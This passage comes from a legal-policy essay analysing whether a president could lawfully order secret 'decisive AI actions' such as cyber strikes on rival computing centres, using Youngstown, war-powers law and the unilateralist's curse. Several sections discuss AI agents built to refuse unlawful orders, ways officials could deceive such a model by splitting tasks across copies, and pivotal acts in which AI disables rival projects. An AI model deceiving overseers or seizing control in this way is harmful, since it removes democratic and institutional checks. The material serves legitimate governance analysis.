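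Members of Congress would have trouble suing over action A. When thirty-one members sued over the Kosovo air war, an appeals court held in *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000) that they lacked standing, partly because Congress had other tools, such as its control of money. That reasoning is weaker when members do not know there is anything to vote on. But members who have not heard of a strike cannot sue over it either, and the few who receive a classified briefing may not repeat its contents in a public complaint.

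### Secrets and political questions

A plaintiff with standing still has to prove the case. Under the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the government can withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would harm national security. Sometimes a court then dismisses the whole suit. For example, five men sued a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had arranged the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. The government intervened and claimed the privilege, and in 2010 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case by six votes to five. The rivals in action C could face the same obstacle if the government claimed the privilege to protect the laboratory, although they would not need secret evidence to show that their systems had failed.

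AI makes a secret program even harder to understand. Rozenshtein uses law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" to describe an AI system inside a classified program whose workings nobody can fully explain. A judge who saw every secret document might still not learn why the system had chosen its targets.

The owner of a building that American forces have destroyed abroad faces a further barrier in the political question doctrine, which keeps judges out of decisions that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. In August 1998, after bombings at two American embassies in Africa, President Clinton ordered a missile strike on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that he said was connected to Osama bin Laden and to chemical weapons. The owners denied it and sued. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed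 their claims under the doctrine. The majority would not second-guess a president's reasons for attacking a foreign target.

A challenger to action A should therefore avoid arguing that the strike was unwise or that the intelligence was wrong. The *El-Shifa* majority distinguished those claims from purely legal ones, such as whether the government had the authority to act. The Supreme Court similarly held in 2012, earlier in the Jerusalem passport dispute, that judges could decide whether the passport statute was constitutional. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote separately in *El-Shifa* that courts should not use the political question doctrine to avoid claims that the executive had violated a statute, because doing so would quietly enlarge presidential power. He is now on the Supreme Court, so a lawyer who found a clear prohibition in step two could quote at least one sitting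 justice.

The challenger would also sue an official rather than the president. In *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867), the Supreme Court refused to order Andrew Johnson to stop enforcing the laws that governed the defeated Southern states. The justices worried about what would happen if he disobeyed. The steel companies named Sawyer for the same reason, and an injunction against him was enough because Truman needed people to run the mills. In action A, a judge would have only until the night of the attack to find the official who controls access to the system.

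### Officials who refuse

Subordinates who refused to cooperate have stopped a president when no court could. In March 2004, the Justice Department concluded that part of Bush's surveillance program had no adequate legal basis. The attorney general was in the hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the program. Jack Goldsmith, the head of OLC, supported him. The White House renewed the program anyway, but Bush agreed to change it when Comey and other officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign. The public did not know about the dispute at the time.

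The threat worked because Bush would have had to explain the resignations a few months before an election. A more determined president can look for someone else to carry out the order. In 1973, when Nixon wanted to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate, his attorney general and deputy attorney general both left rather than do it, and the third official in line fired the prosecutor.

Soldiers have less freedom to refuse, because military law presumes that an order is lawful and punishes those who disobey. Their orders protect them unless they knew, or should have known, that the order was illegal. Courts applied that rule to William Calley, the lieutenant who took part in killing unresisting villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. The operators in action A would see a list of foreign machines and perhaps a legal opinion approving the attack. Few could be expected to know that the attack might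 violate the War Powers Resolution, so a lawyer higher up would have to object.

### What changes when AI does the work

Rozenshtein argues that AI will weaken this check. Presidents have always had trouble controlling the executive branch, because millions of employees can delay an instruction, misunderstand it or quietly ignore it. Truman predicted that when Eisenhower, who was used to the army, gave orders in the Oval Office, "nothing will happen." An AI system trained on a president's speeches and decisions could check every memorandum against his wishes and carry out many of those wishes itself. Rozenshtein also cites a Pentagon video analysis program in which 20 people using AI do work that once took 2,000. On those figures, a secret operation would have 1,980 fewer people who might object or reveal it.

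Goldsmith pressed Rozenshtein on this in a conversation published as *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Goldsmith doubted that a system could learn a president's preferences well enough to decide, for example, whether to order a second strike on a suspected drug boat. He also asked what would happen to the deliberation through which officials discover facts the president doesn't know. Rozenshtein retreated to the more modest claim that AI only has to outperform the existing bureaucracy, and said that even ten percent more presidential control would matter a great deal.

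The modest claim is enough for a decisive AI action. The president in action A needs only a machine that can find and exploit flaws in another country's computing centers without a large staff of specialists, not one that can run the whole government as he would. The smaller the staff, the more easily he can choose people who will not refuse.

One response is to make the AI system itself refuse unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when the people instructing them want otherwise. They consider this especially important for agents that exercise government power. They fear that an agent with complete loyalty to its master and no concern for legality would remove the check that human subordinates provide.

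Anthropic includes a similar rule in its published "constitution" for Claude. Abiri (2026) reports in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that under this document Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company has acknowledged that models it supplies to the military might not be trained on it. Abiri adds that American forces kept using Claude in the war against Iran after the government banned it, because it was too deeply embedded in their classified systems to remove quickly. He concludes that public institutions should decide such questions, since even a principled company cannot restrain a state.

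A model built to refuse unlawful orders would also have to determine what the law is, and Rozenshtein notes that nobody has yet worked out how to teach a model what following the law means. Action C may be manageable, because attacking competitors that have attacked nobody is close to an ordinary crime. Action A is much harder, because the model would have to decide whether section 394 implies authority for the strike, whether software can start hostilities, and whether OLC was right about Venezuela. Experienced lawyers disagree on all three questions. A model designed to accept OLC's opinions would refuse nothing that OLC approved, while one designed to reach its own conclusions might refuse a lawful order to stop an attack on American hospitals.

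The model could also be deceived about the facts. The Youngstown category often depends on what Congress knew or approved, and a model inside a classified network has to rely on what people tell it about that. An official could falsely claim to have briefed the Gang of Eight, or divide the operation into harmless-looking tasks and give each one to a different copy of the model.

A narrower design would have the model check procedure instead of settling constitutional law. Before taking part in anything like action A, it could require a signed finding or a named statute, along with the congressional committees' confirmation that they had been notified. This check would not make an unlawful strike lawful, but it would ensure that someone outside the executive branch knew about the strike beforehand. It would need an exception for an attack already under way, and a president could try to use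 that exception for everything. He could also order a version of the model without the check, and the engineers asked to remove it would then face the choice Comey faced in 2004.

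## Four actions put through the steps, and what the test does not measure

Counsel can now classify the four test actions. Each classification is a prediction of how a careful judge would rule if a case ever reached one, and a competent government lawyer could argue for a category more favorable to the president for each action. Even a correct classification would settle only the president's legal authority, not whether the people bound by his decision have reason to accept it. His having won an election gives them less reason than presidents tend to assume.

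### Action A: the strike abroad

The statute that best supports action A, the military's secret strike on a foreign state's computing centers, is 10 U.S.C. 394. It affirms that the military may conduct clandestine cyber operations but does not authorize any particular attack. The strongest prohibition is the War Powers Resolution, if the strike counts as hostilities. Presidents have ordered many short strikes without Congress's approval, but none was meant to put a major power out of a technological race permanently, and Stuxnet, the nearest secret precedent, did far less damage. The president would therefore have to rely on the power to order limited strikes that OLC says the commander in chief has. Action A fits OLC's test for that power badly because of its purpose and the risk of a wider war.

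Category three is the most likely result, though not by much. A judge would first have to agree that wrecking a state's equipment through a network counts as hostilities. The president's lawyers would then argue that section 2(c), which lists a few grounds for using force, only states Congress's opinion. But the duty to consult Congress "in every possible instance" is harder to dismiss as an opinion, and consultation is plainly possible when an operation takes months to prepare.

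The lawyers can call the strike hostilities, a covert action or a sensitive military cyber operation, but under each label the law requires someone to tell at least a few members of Congress, if only afterward. A president who intends to tell nobody therefore intends to break the law. The government would still prefer a military label because an unreported covert action falls into category three. Failing to give a notice due only after a military attack, by contrast, does not prove that the attack was unlawful when it began.

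The best contrary reading puts action A in category two. On this view, using software does not introduce armed forces, section 394 takes the operation out of the covert action statute, and Congress has said nothing else. The president may then order a strike that risks no American troops, as OLC's Venezuela opinion suggests. Each of these claims is defensible, but the president needs all of them to hold. It would be much easier to reach a different result if the foreign state were already using the centers to attack the United States.

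### Action B: the shutdown at home

Action B, in which officials secretly shut down private American computing centers, is the closest of the four to the steel seizure. Section 706 of the Communications Act gives the president the best statutory support, but it may not cover computing centers, and the president could not use it in secret. No statute expressly forbids civilian officials to switch the machines off, but the procedures Congress enacted and the requisition power it let lapse imply a prohibition. The president has almost no independent power over private property at home, so action B probably belongs in category three, where Jackson put Truman's order.

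Two differences from Youngstown help the president. Congress has never rejected a power to close AI centers, whereas it rejected a seizure power in 1947, and the danger comes from the machines rather than from a work stoppage. His lawyers could compare the shutdown to pulling down a house to keep a fire from spreading, which the common law has long excused. This is the best contrary reading, but it has two weaknesses. The general power to protect public safety belongs to the states, and the danger is less obvious than a fire, since the owners in action B may sincerely believe that their system is safe.

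The most useful past practice to cite is Roosevelt's seizure of the North American Aviation plant in California in June 1941, which Truman's lawyers treated as their chief precedent. Jackson, who had been attorney general at the time, explained in his concurrence (text at FindLaw) why that case was different: the company was under contract to supply the military, the plant contained government-owned machinery, a statute allowed seizures of plants that refused government orders, and the owners had all but consented. Consent would also change the analysis of action B. If a laboratory's directors were frightened by their own system and asked officials to disconnect it, the president would need very little authority to help them.

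### Action C: the laboratory's attack

In action C, a laboratory attacks its rivals' systems while holding a secret presidential memorandum. The legal question is whether a memorandum can suspend the criminal law. No statute authorizes the attack, the hacking law prohibits it, and no president is known to have licensed one company to sabotage others. English kings once claimed the power to suspend acts of Parliament or excuse favored people from obeying them. Parliament condemned both practices in the Bill of Rights of 1689, and a century later the American framers required the president to see that the laws are "faithfully executed."

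The president has his own powers to influence whom the Justice Department prosecutes and to pardon people after the fact, but neither makes the attack lawful. A decision not to prosecute lasts only while the officials who made it are in office, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, which is longer than a presidential term.

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to authorize private attacks through letters of marque, which were licenses that let privately owned ships capture another country's ships. That makes action C the clearest category three case of the four. The best counterargument is that the laboratory would be acting as the government's agent in a covert action, but a finding cannot authorize a crime, and the hacking law's exemption covers government agencies, not companies. If Congress licensed the attack, the result would change for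 the foreign rivals, but the American rivals could still argue that Congress had taken their property without compensation or a hearing.

Jackson's categories hardly fit the variant in which the president knows about the plan and lets it happen. He may have failed in his duty to enforce the law, but a court is very unlikely to order him to do so, so impeachment is the only realistic remedy.

### Action D: the permanent watch

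Action D, the permanent monitoring of the world's large computing facilities, has to be classified in two parts. The domestic part is in category three, because it bypasses FISA's exclusive procedures. The foreign part is probably in category two, because presidents have long spied abroad and Congress knows it. It comes close to category one if the intelligence committees have also received a full account and Congress has specifically authorized the money.

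The best contrary reading of the domestic part is that Congress cannot limit the president's power to gather foreign intelligence, but little supports it beyond the surveillance appeals court's 2002 remark. The kind of data the system collects matters more. If it measured only electricity use and chip activity, officials might avoid FISA, but they would still need a lawful way to put their sensors inside private buildings.

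The lawfulness of the foreign monitoring does not make the domestic monitoring in the same order lawful. The data is harder to separate than the legal categories, because a facility in Ireland may hold the files of people in Ohio. Counsel would have to rewrite the order so that the foreign monitoring could run without the domestic monitoring. If the engineers reported that this was impossible, counsel should not approve the order.

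| | A: strike abroad | B: shutdown at home | C: laboratory's attack | D: permanent monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best statute | 10 U.S.C. 394 | Section 706 of the Communications Act | None | Foreign: specifically authorized intelligence funding. Domestic: FISA's own procedures |
| Strongest prohibition | War Powers Resolution; covert action statute if unreported | Implied, from the procedures Congress chose | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Domestic: FISA's exclusive means rule |
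| Known practice | Short, mostly public strikes; Stuxnet | North American Aviation, 1941 | None | Espionage abroad; the disputed Bush program at home |
| Independent power | Limited strikes, on OLC's view | Almost none | Choosing whom to prosecute; pardons | Intelligence gathering, mainly abroad |
| Likeliest category | Three, narrowly | Three | Three, clearly | Foreign: two. Domestic: three |
| Best contrary reading | Two: software introduces no forces | Two: Congress never considered uncontrollable AI, and officials may stop a fire | The laboratory is the government's agent | Congress cannot limit foreign intelligence gathering |
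| Fact that would change the result | The target is already attacking | The owners consent | Congress licenses the attack | The system reads no communications |

### Changing one fact at a time

If the foreign state in action A is already using its centers to shut down American hospitals, the president may act without Congress, but only to stop the attack. If two of the state's forty centers are running the attack, he has a strong case for disabling those two and the networks that support them, and a much weaker one for destroying the other thirty-eight so that the state can never compete again. He must still report to Congress. An ongoing attack also helps him in action B. If a domestic system is breaking into other people's computers, officials have grounds to ask a judge for a warrant and no longer have to rely on the president's word.

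Suppose there is no attack, but the president makes a proper finding for action A and reports it to both intelligence committees beforehand. This removes the easiest objection to the order, but the main dispute remains because a finding cannot authorize hostilities. The report matters more practically than legally, since it gives a few members of Congress time to object.

A secret statute would have the largest effect. The Constitution lets each house leave out of its published journal anything it thinks requires secrecy, and the closed session of 1811 is a precedent for passing laws in secret. A secret act that clearly authorized the strike would put action A in category one. One that expressly authorized action D would satisfy FISA, but the Fourth Amendment would still limit searches. Jackson counted 99 statutory emergency powers that the attorney general had listed for Congress in 1939.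 He preferred powers granted by statute because "[t]he public may know the extent and limitations" of them and the people affected can learn their rights. But in action B, the owners of the centers could learn nothing from an act they were not allowed to read, and a court would probably refuse to punish them for disobeying it.

If officials in action B disconnected the machines for three days, damaged nothing and told Congress the same afternoon, the order would probably stay in category three, since the president would still lack a statute and still bypass the procedures Congress enacted. But it would resemble the short, self-ending seizure on which Frankfurter reserved judgment, and a judge might well let the three days run out before ruling. Reversibility would help action A too. Switching a rival's centers off for a week is easier to defend as a limited operation than wrecking them, and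 it leaves Congress with something to decide. Counsel should check that the pause is reversible, though, because in a close race a competitor may use a short interruption to take a lead that nobody can later undo.

### Does an election make the act legitimate?

A president who had lost all these arguments might appeal to his election. He could say that only the president and vice president are chosen by the whole country, and that voters know the president will have to make national security decisions he cannot explain at the time. When people authorize someone to decide for them, he might argue, that person's decisions count as theirs. He would conclude that if he approves a decisive AI action, the American people have approved it, and it has democratic legitimacy whatever lawyers think of the statutes.

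Jackson accepted the first of these premises. He described the president as someone "in whose choice the whole Nation has a part," but took this as a reason not to add to the powers of an already strong office. He also quoted Woodrow Wilson's remark that a president who rightly interprets the national thought and boldly insists on it is "irresistible." Wilson was describing a leader who takes a position in public and wins the country over. A president who gives a secret order has not tried to persuade the public, so he cannot know whether he has interpreted the national thought rightly.

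His election supports the order only if voters could later hold him responsible for it, and they cannot judge what they do not know about. Milder secrecy already causes this problem. Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reported that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models. People outside the government did not know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. But they knew it existed and could demand to see it, whereas voters would not know about action A at all. A second-term president cannot run again in any case.

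Congress also has an electoral mandate, and it represents a wider range of voters, including those who opposed the president. Its members have to argue with one another before they can act. A president who bypasses them denies their voters a say in the decision. Even if he considers his own election more important, his voters chose him under a constitution that gives Congress the power to declare war, so they authorized him to hold an office with limits.

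The people most affected by actions A and D mostly live abroad and had no vote in choosing the president. Trump won in 2024 with about 77 million votes, fewer than one for every hundred people alive. A defender can correctly reply that ordinary foreign policy, including wars and tariffs, also affects foreigners, and no democracy lets them vote on it. But after an ordinary tariff or even a lost war, people abroad usually still have governments that can bargain, retaliate or recover. A decisive AI action is designed to take away much of that ability, so the usual excuse for leaving foreigners out is weakest here.

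The best reply to the complaint about secrecy is that voters choose someone whose judgment they trust and do not approve each decision in advance. People don't consider a hostage rescue undemocratic because the president kept the date secret. This is a good defense of secrets that come out later, but it doesn't cover action A, because the government intends never to reveal its part and the public could not reverse the result if it found out. Keeping a date secret is also different from keeping a policy secret. Americans do not know their country's nuclear targets, but they know that the president can order a launch, and they can argue about whether he should. Congress could likewise debate openly, without naming a country or a method, whether any president may carry out a decisive AI action.

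The other reply is that there may be no time to ask, and that people would obviously consent to being saved. Consent that someone would have given is sometimes enough, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious stranger. But the surgeon tells the patient afterward, and other surgeons can check whether the operation was needed. A president who expects the public to agree has good reason to tell it afterward, so one who plans to hide the act forever probably doubts that the public would agree.

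A president's approval still carries more weight than that of a laboratory's chief executive, because citizens elected the president. A president who told Congress promptly and accepted its decision could reasonably claim to be acting for the country.

### Five careful people

Legitimacy aside, there is a statistical reason to distrust a decision that one person can make alone, even if that person is honest and well informed. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who can each take a step alone that affects everyone. They all want the best for everyone, and each acts if he thinks the step would do more good than harm, but their estimates contain random errors. If the step is in fact harmful, most of them will see this, but the one who overestimates its value the most will go ahead and cause the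 harm even if the others hold back. The more people who could act, the more likely it is that one of them will.

If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be a good one, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose five governments or laboratories could each carry out a decisive AI action that would be a mistake, and each has a 5 percent chance of deciding to do it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The 5 percent is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. The same arithmetic applies to five successive presidents who each have the power and one opportunity to use it.

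The paper's own figures are higher because its actors make larger errors. In one example, the harm equals the standard deviation of the errors. A single actor would then wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of four actors does so is about half.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of the paper's historical examples, shows how this can happen to a conscientious person. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to the paper, started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, believing that he had overestimated the German threat. A president who reads an intelligence report about a rival's AI program is in much the same position, but may complete his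 response in one night.

One remedy is for each actor to be more cautious than his own estimate suggests. In another of the paper's calculations, someone who is the only one able to act should do so whenever he expects any benefit. If three others could do the same thing, he should act only if his estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the standard deviation of the errors in the estimates. This is because if the others have considered the same choice and held back, their restraint is evidence that he is wrong. When a president says that nobody else has the courage to act, the inaction he describes is often evidence of this kind.

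Another remedy is to require a second approval. If each person has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving, and their errors are independent, the chance that both wrongly approve is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If all five actors follow this rule, the chance that at least one goes wrong drops from 23 percent to a little over 1 percent. On these figures, an independent second approval reduces the risk more than a very large improvement in one person's judgment would.

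Real approvals are rarely independent. The second official usually reads the same intelligence report, hears the same briefing and knows that the president has already said yes. He may also owe the president his job. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the four officials Trump picked in October 2026 to lead the government's work on advanced AI report to him and his chief of staff. If all four approved an order, they would add much less protection than four strangers. Rozenshtein raised the possibility of an AI system trained to predict the president's wishes. Such a system would be no better as a second reviewer, because it would tend to repeat the president's mistakes.

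A small amount of dependence undoes most of the benefit. Suppose the second official goes along with half of the president's wrong decisions. The chance of a wrong approval is then 2.5 percent, ten times what it would be if the two judged independently. With five actors, the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 12 percent. Members of Congress from the other party, with their own staff and access to the raw intelligence, are more likely to notice an error. This is a practical argument for the notice rules, separate from any argument based on the text of the Constitution.

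Requiring a second approval also has a drawback. Bostrom and colleagues point out that giving each person a veto, as the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have, makes a group more likely to block a good step. If each of two approvers has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing a step that would save everyone, requiring both raises the chance of a wrong refusal to nearly 10 percent. Someone who thinks that extinction is near will give that risk more weight. But if the danger allows, the approvers can reconsider a refusal the next morning, which they can't do with a decisive AI action once it is taken.

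One of the paper's recommendations is that people in this position defer to existing laws and institutions if the bias toward acting would disappear when everyone did so. The Youngstown test does this within the United States by sending most such decisions to Congress, but it does not constrain other countries. If every country defers only to its own law, the one with the most favorable view of the action will carry it out. The paper also suggests that everyone the action affects might count as a voter, rather than only those able to take it. That would include people abroad who had no part in electing the president.

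The paper raises a case that is awkward for this reasoning. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. An official who exposed action A the night before it began would be acting alone in the same way. One answer in the paper is to also count the views of people without access, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to speak. A leak to a congressional committee is even easier to defend, because it lets a larger group make the decision, which the president's order prevents.

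### The trouble with planning it

Planning a decisive AI action can do harm long before anyone orders it. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues against laboratories planning to build a powerful AI and use it to shut down every other AI project by force. He predicts that such a laboratory would have to hire people who tolerate an adversarial attitude to the rest of the world. Outsiders would stop trusting it, its staff would come to suspect one another, and once it had a powerful system it would be under pressure to use that system before competitors could respond. As people changed jobs, word of the plan would spread. Other laboratories would then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would race harder and take more risks.

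Critch accepts much of the case for a pivotal act. He agrees that unsafe AI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe system appears, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. He denies that the first laboratory must therefore attack the rest. Well before that point, it could show skeptical, influential outsiders what its system can do, and they could help bring in regulation. He also thinks humanity should have tools that can destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AI system loose on the internet, as long as the AI laboratories are not the ones planning to build them.

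A president's approval does not meet this objection. In action C, it does not put the government in charge, because the laboratory still does everything Critch warns about and the memorandum only adds a promise of protection. Actions A and B do put the government in charge, but Critch wants the tools to rest on the agreement of a broad group of people and institutions, and a handful of officials with a secret order do not provide that. His prediction about staff also applies to a government unit, since one that trains for months to cripple another country's industry will attract people who want to do it.

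Critics replied that he was too optimistic. One commenter wrote that people who favor pivotal acts have mostly given up on persuading governments, so it does not help to tell them the job belongs to the United Nations. A second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), proposed that many states and companies could each make part of the change, for example by installing devices in their own territory that would disable computers running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that this sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to a country that refused to take part. These are fair questions, and action D raises all of them. But unlike a secret order, a process with many participants at least gives someone the chance to ask them before the devices are switched on.

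### What a rival would do about it

Governments would react to the prospect of a decisive AI action as well as to the action itself. A rival state's worst fear is what Patell and Guest call "trampling", in which the United States uses its lead in AI to threaten the rival's survival. A frightened government might go to war to prevent this, though the experts Patell and Guest cite disagree sharply about how likely that is. It might also take more risks in its own AI program to keep up, which would raise the chance of the accident that pivotal acts are supposed to prevent.

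A promise of restraint from the United States would be hard to believe, for two main reasons that Patell and Guest give. A country that has become overwhelmingly powerful may no longer care about the penalties that once kept it honest. Its leaders also get replaced, or change their minds once domination becomes possible. An aggressive government would make the same promise as a peaceful one and wait. Sacrifices made to show good faith don't distinguish the two, because the aggressive government has even more to gain from being believed.

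The paper is more hopeful about reassuring rivals once it allows for ordinary uncertainty. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to having one, or that it would use one. Modest reassurance may then be enough to keep the rival from attacking. The paper suggests writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for how American AI systems behave, and giving Congress a larger part in any decision to strike first. Involving Congress helps because a president who broke a public commitment would face opponents who knew about it. The paper acknowledges, however, that American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign enemy.

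Some Americans would call this a concession to adversaries. Patell and Guest answer that its purpose is to spare the United States a war. They add that during the Cold War the country sometimes chose nuclear forces that made war less likely over forces better suited to winning one.

The classification of action A therefore matters outside the courtroom too. Foreign intelligence services can read American statutes, OLC's published opinions and the newspapers. If they conclude that one person may lawfully order such a strike and tell nobody, no treaty, speech or vote in Congress can reassure them much, since the next president could cancel it in private. If they see that the order would need a vote, or that legislators from both parties would at least have to know about it, they have some reason to expect a warning. A president may keep the option of acting alone only for flexibility, but rivals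 still have to plan for its use, and they may decide to act first.
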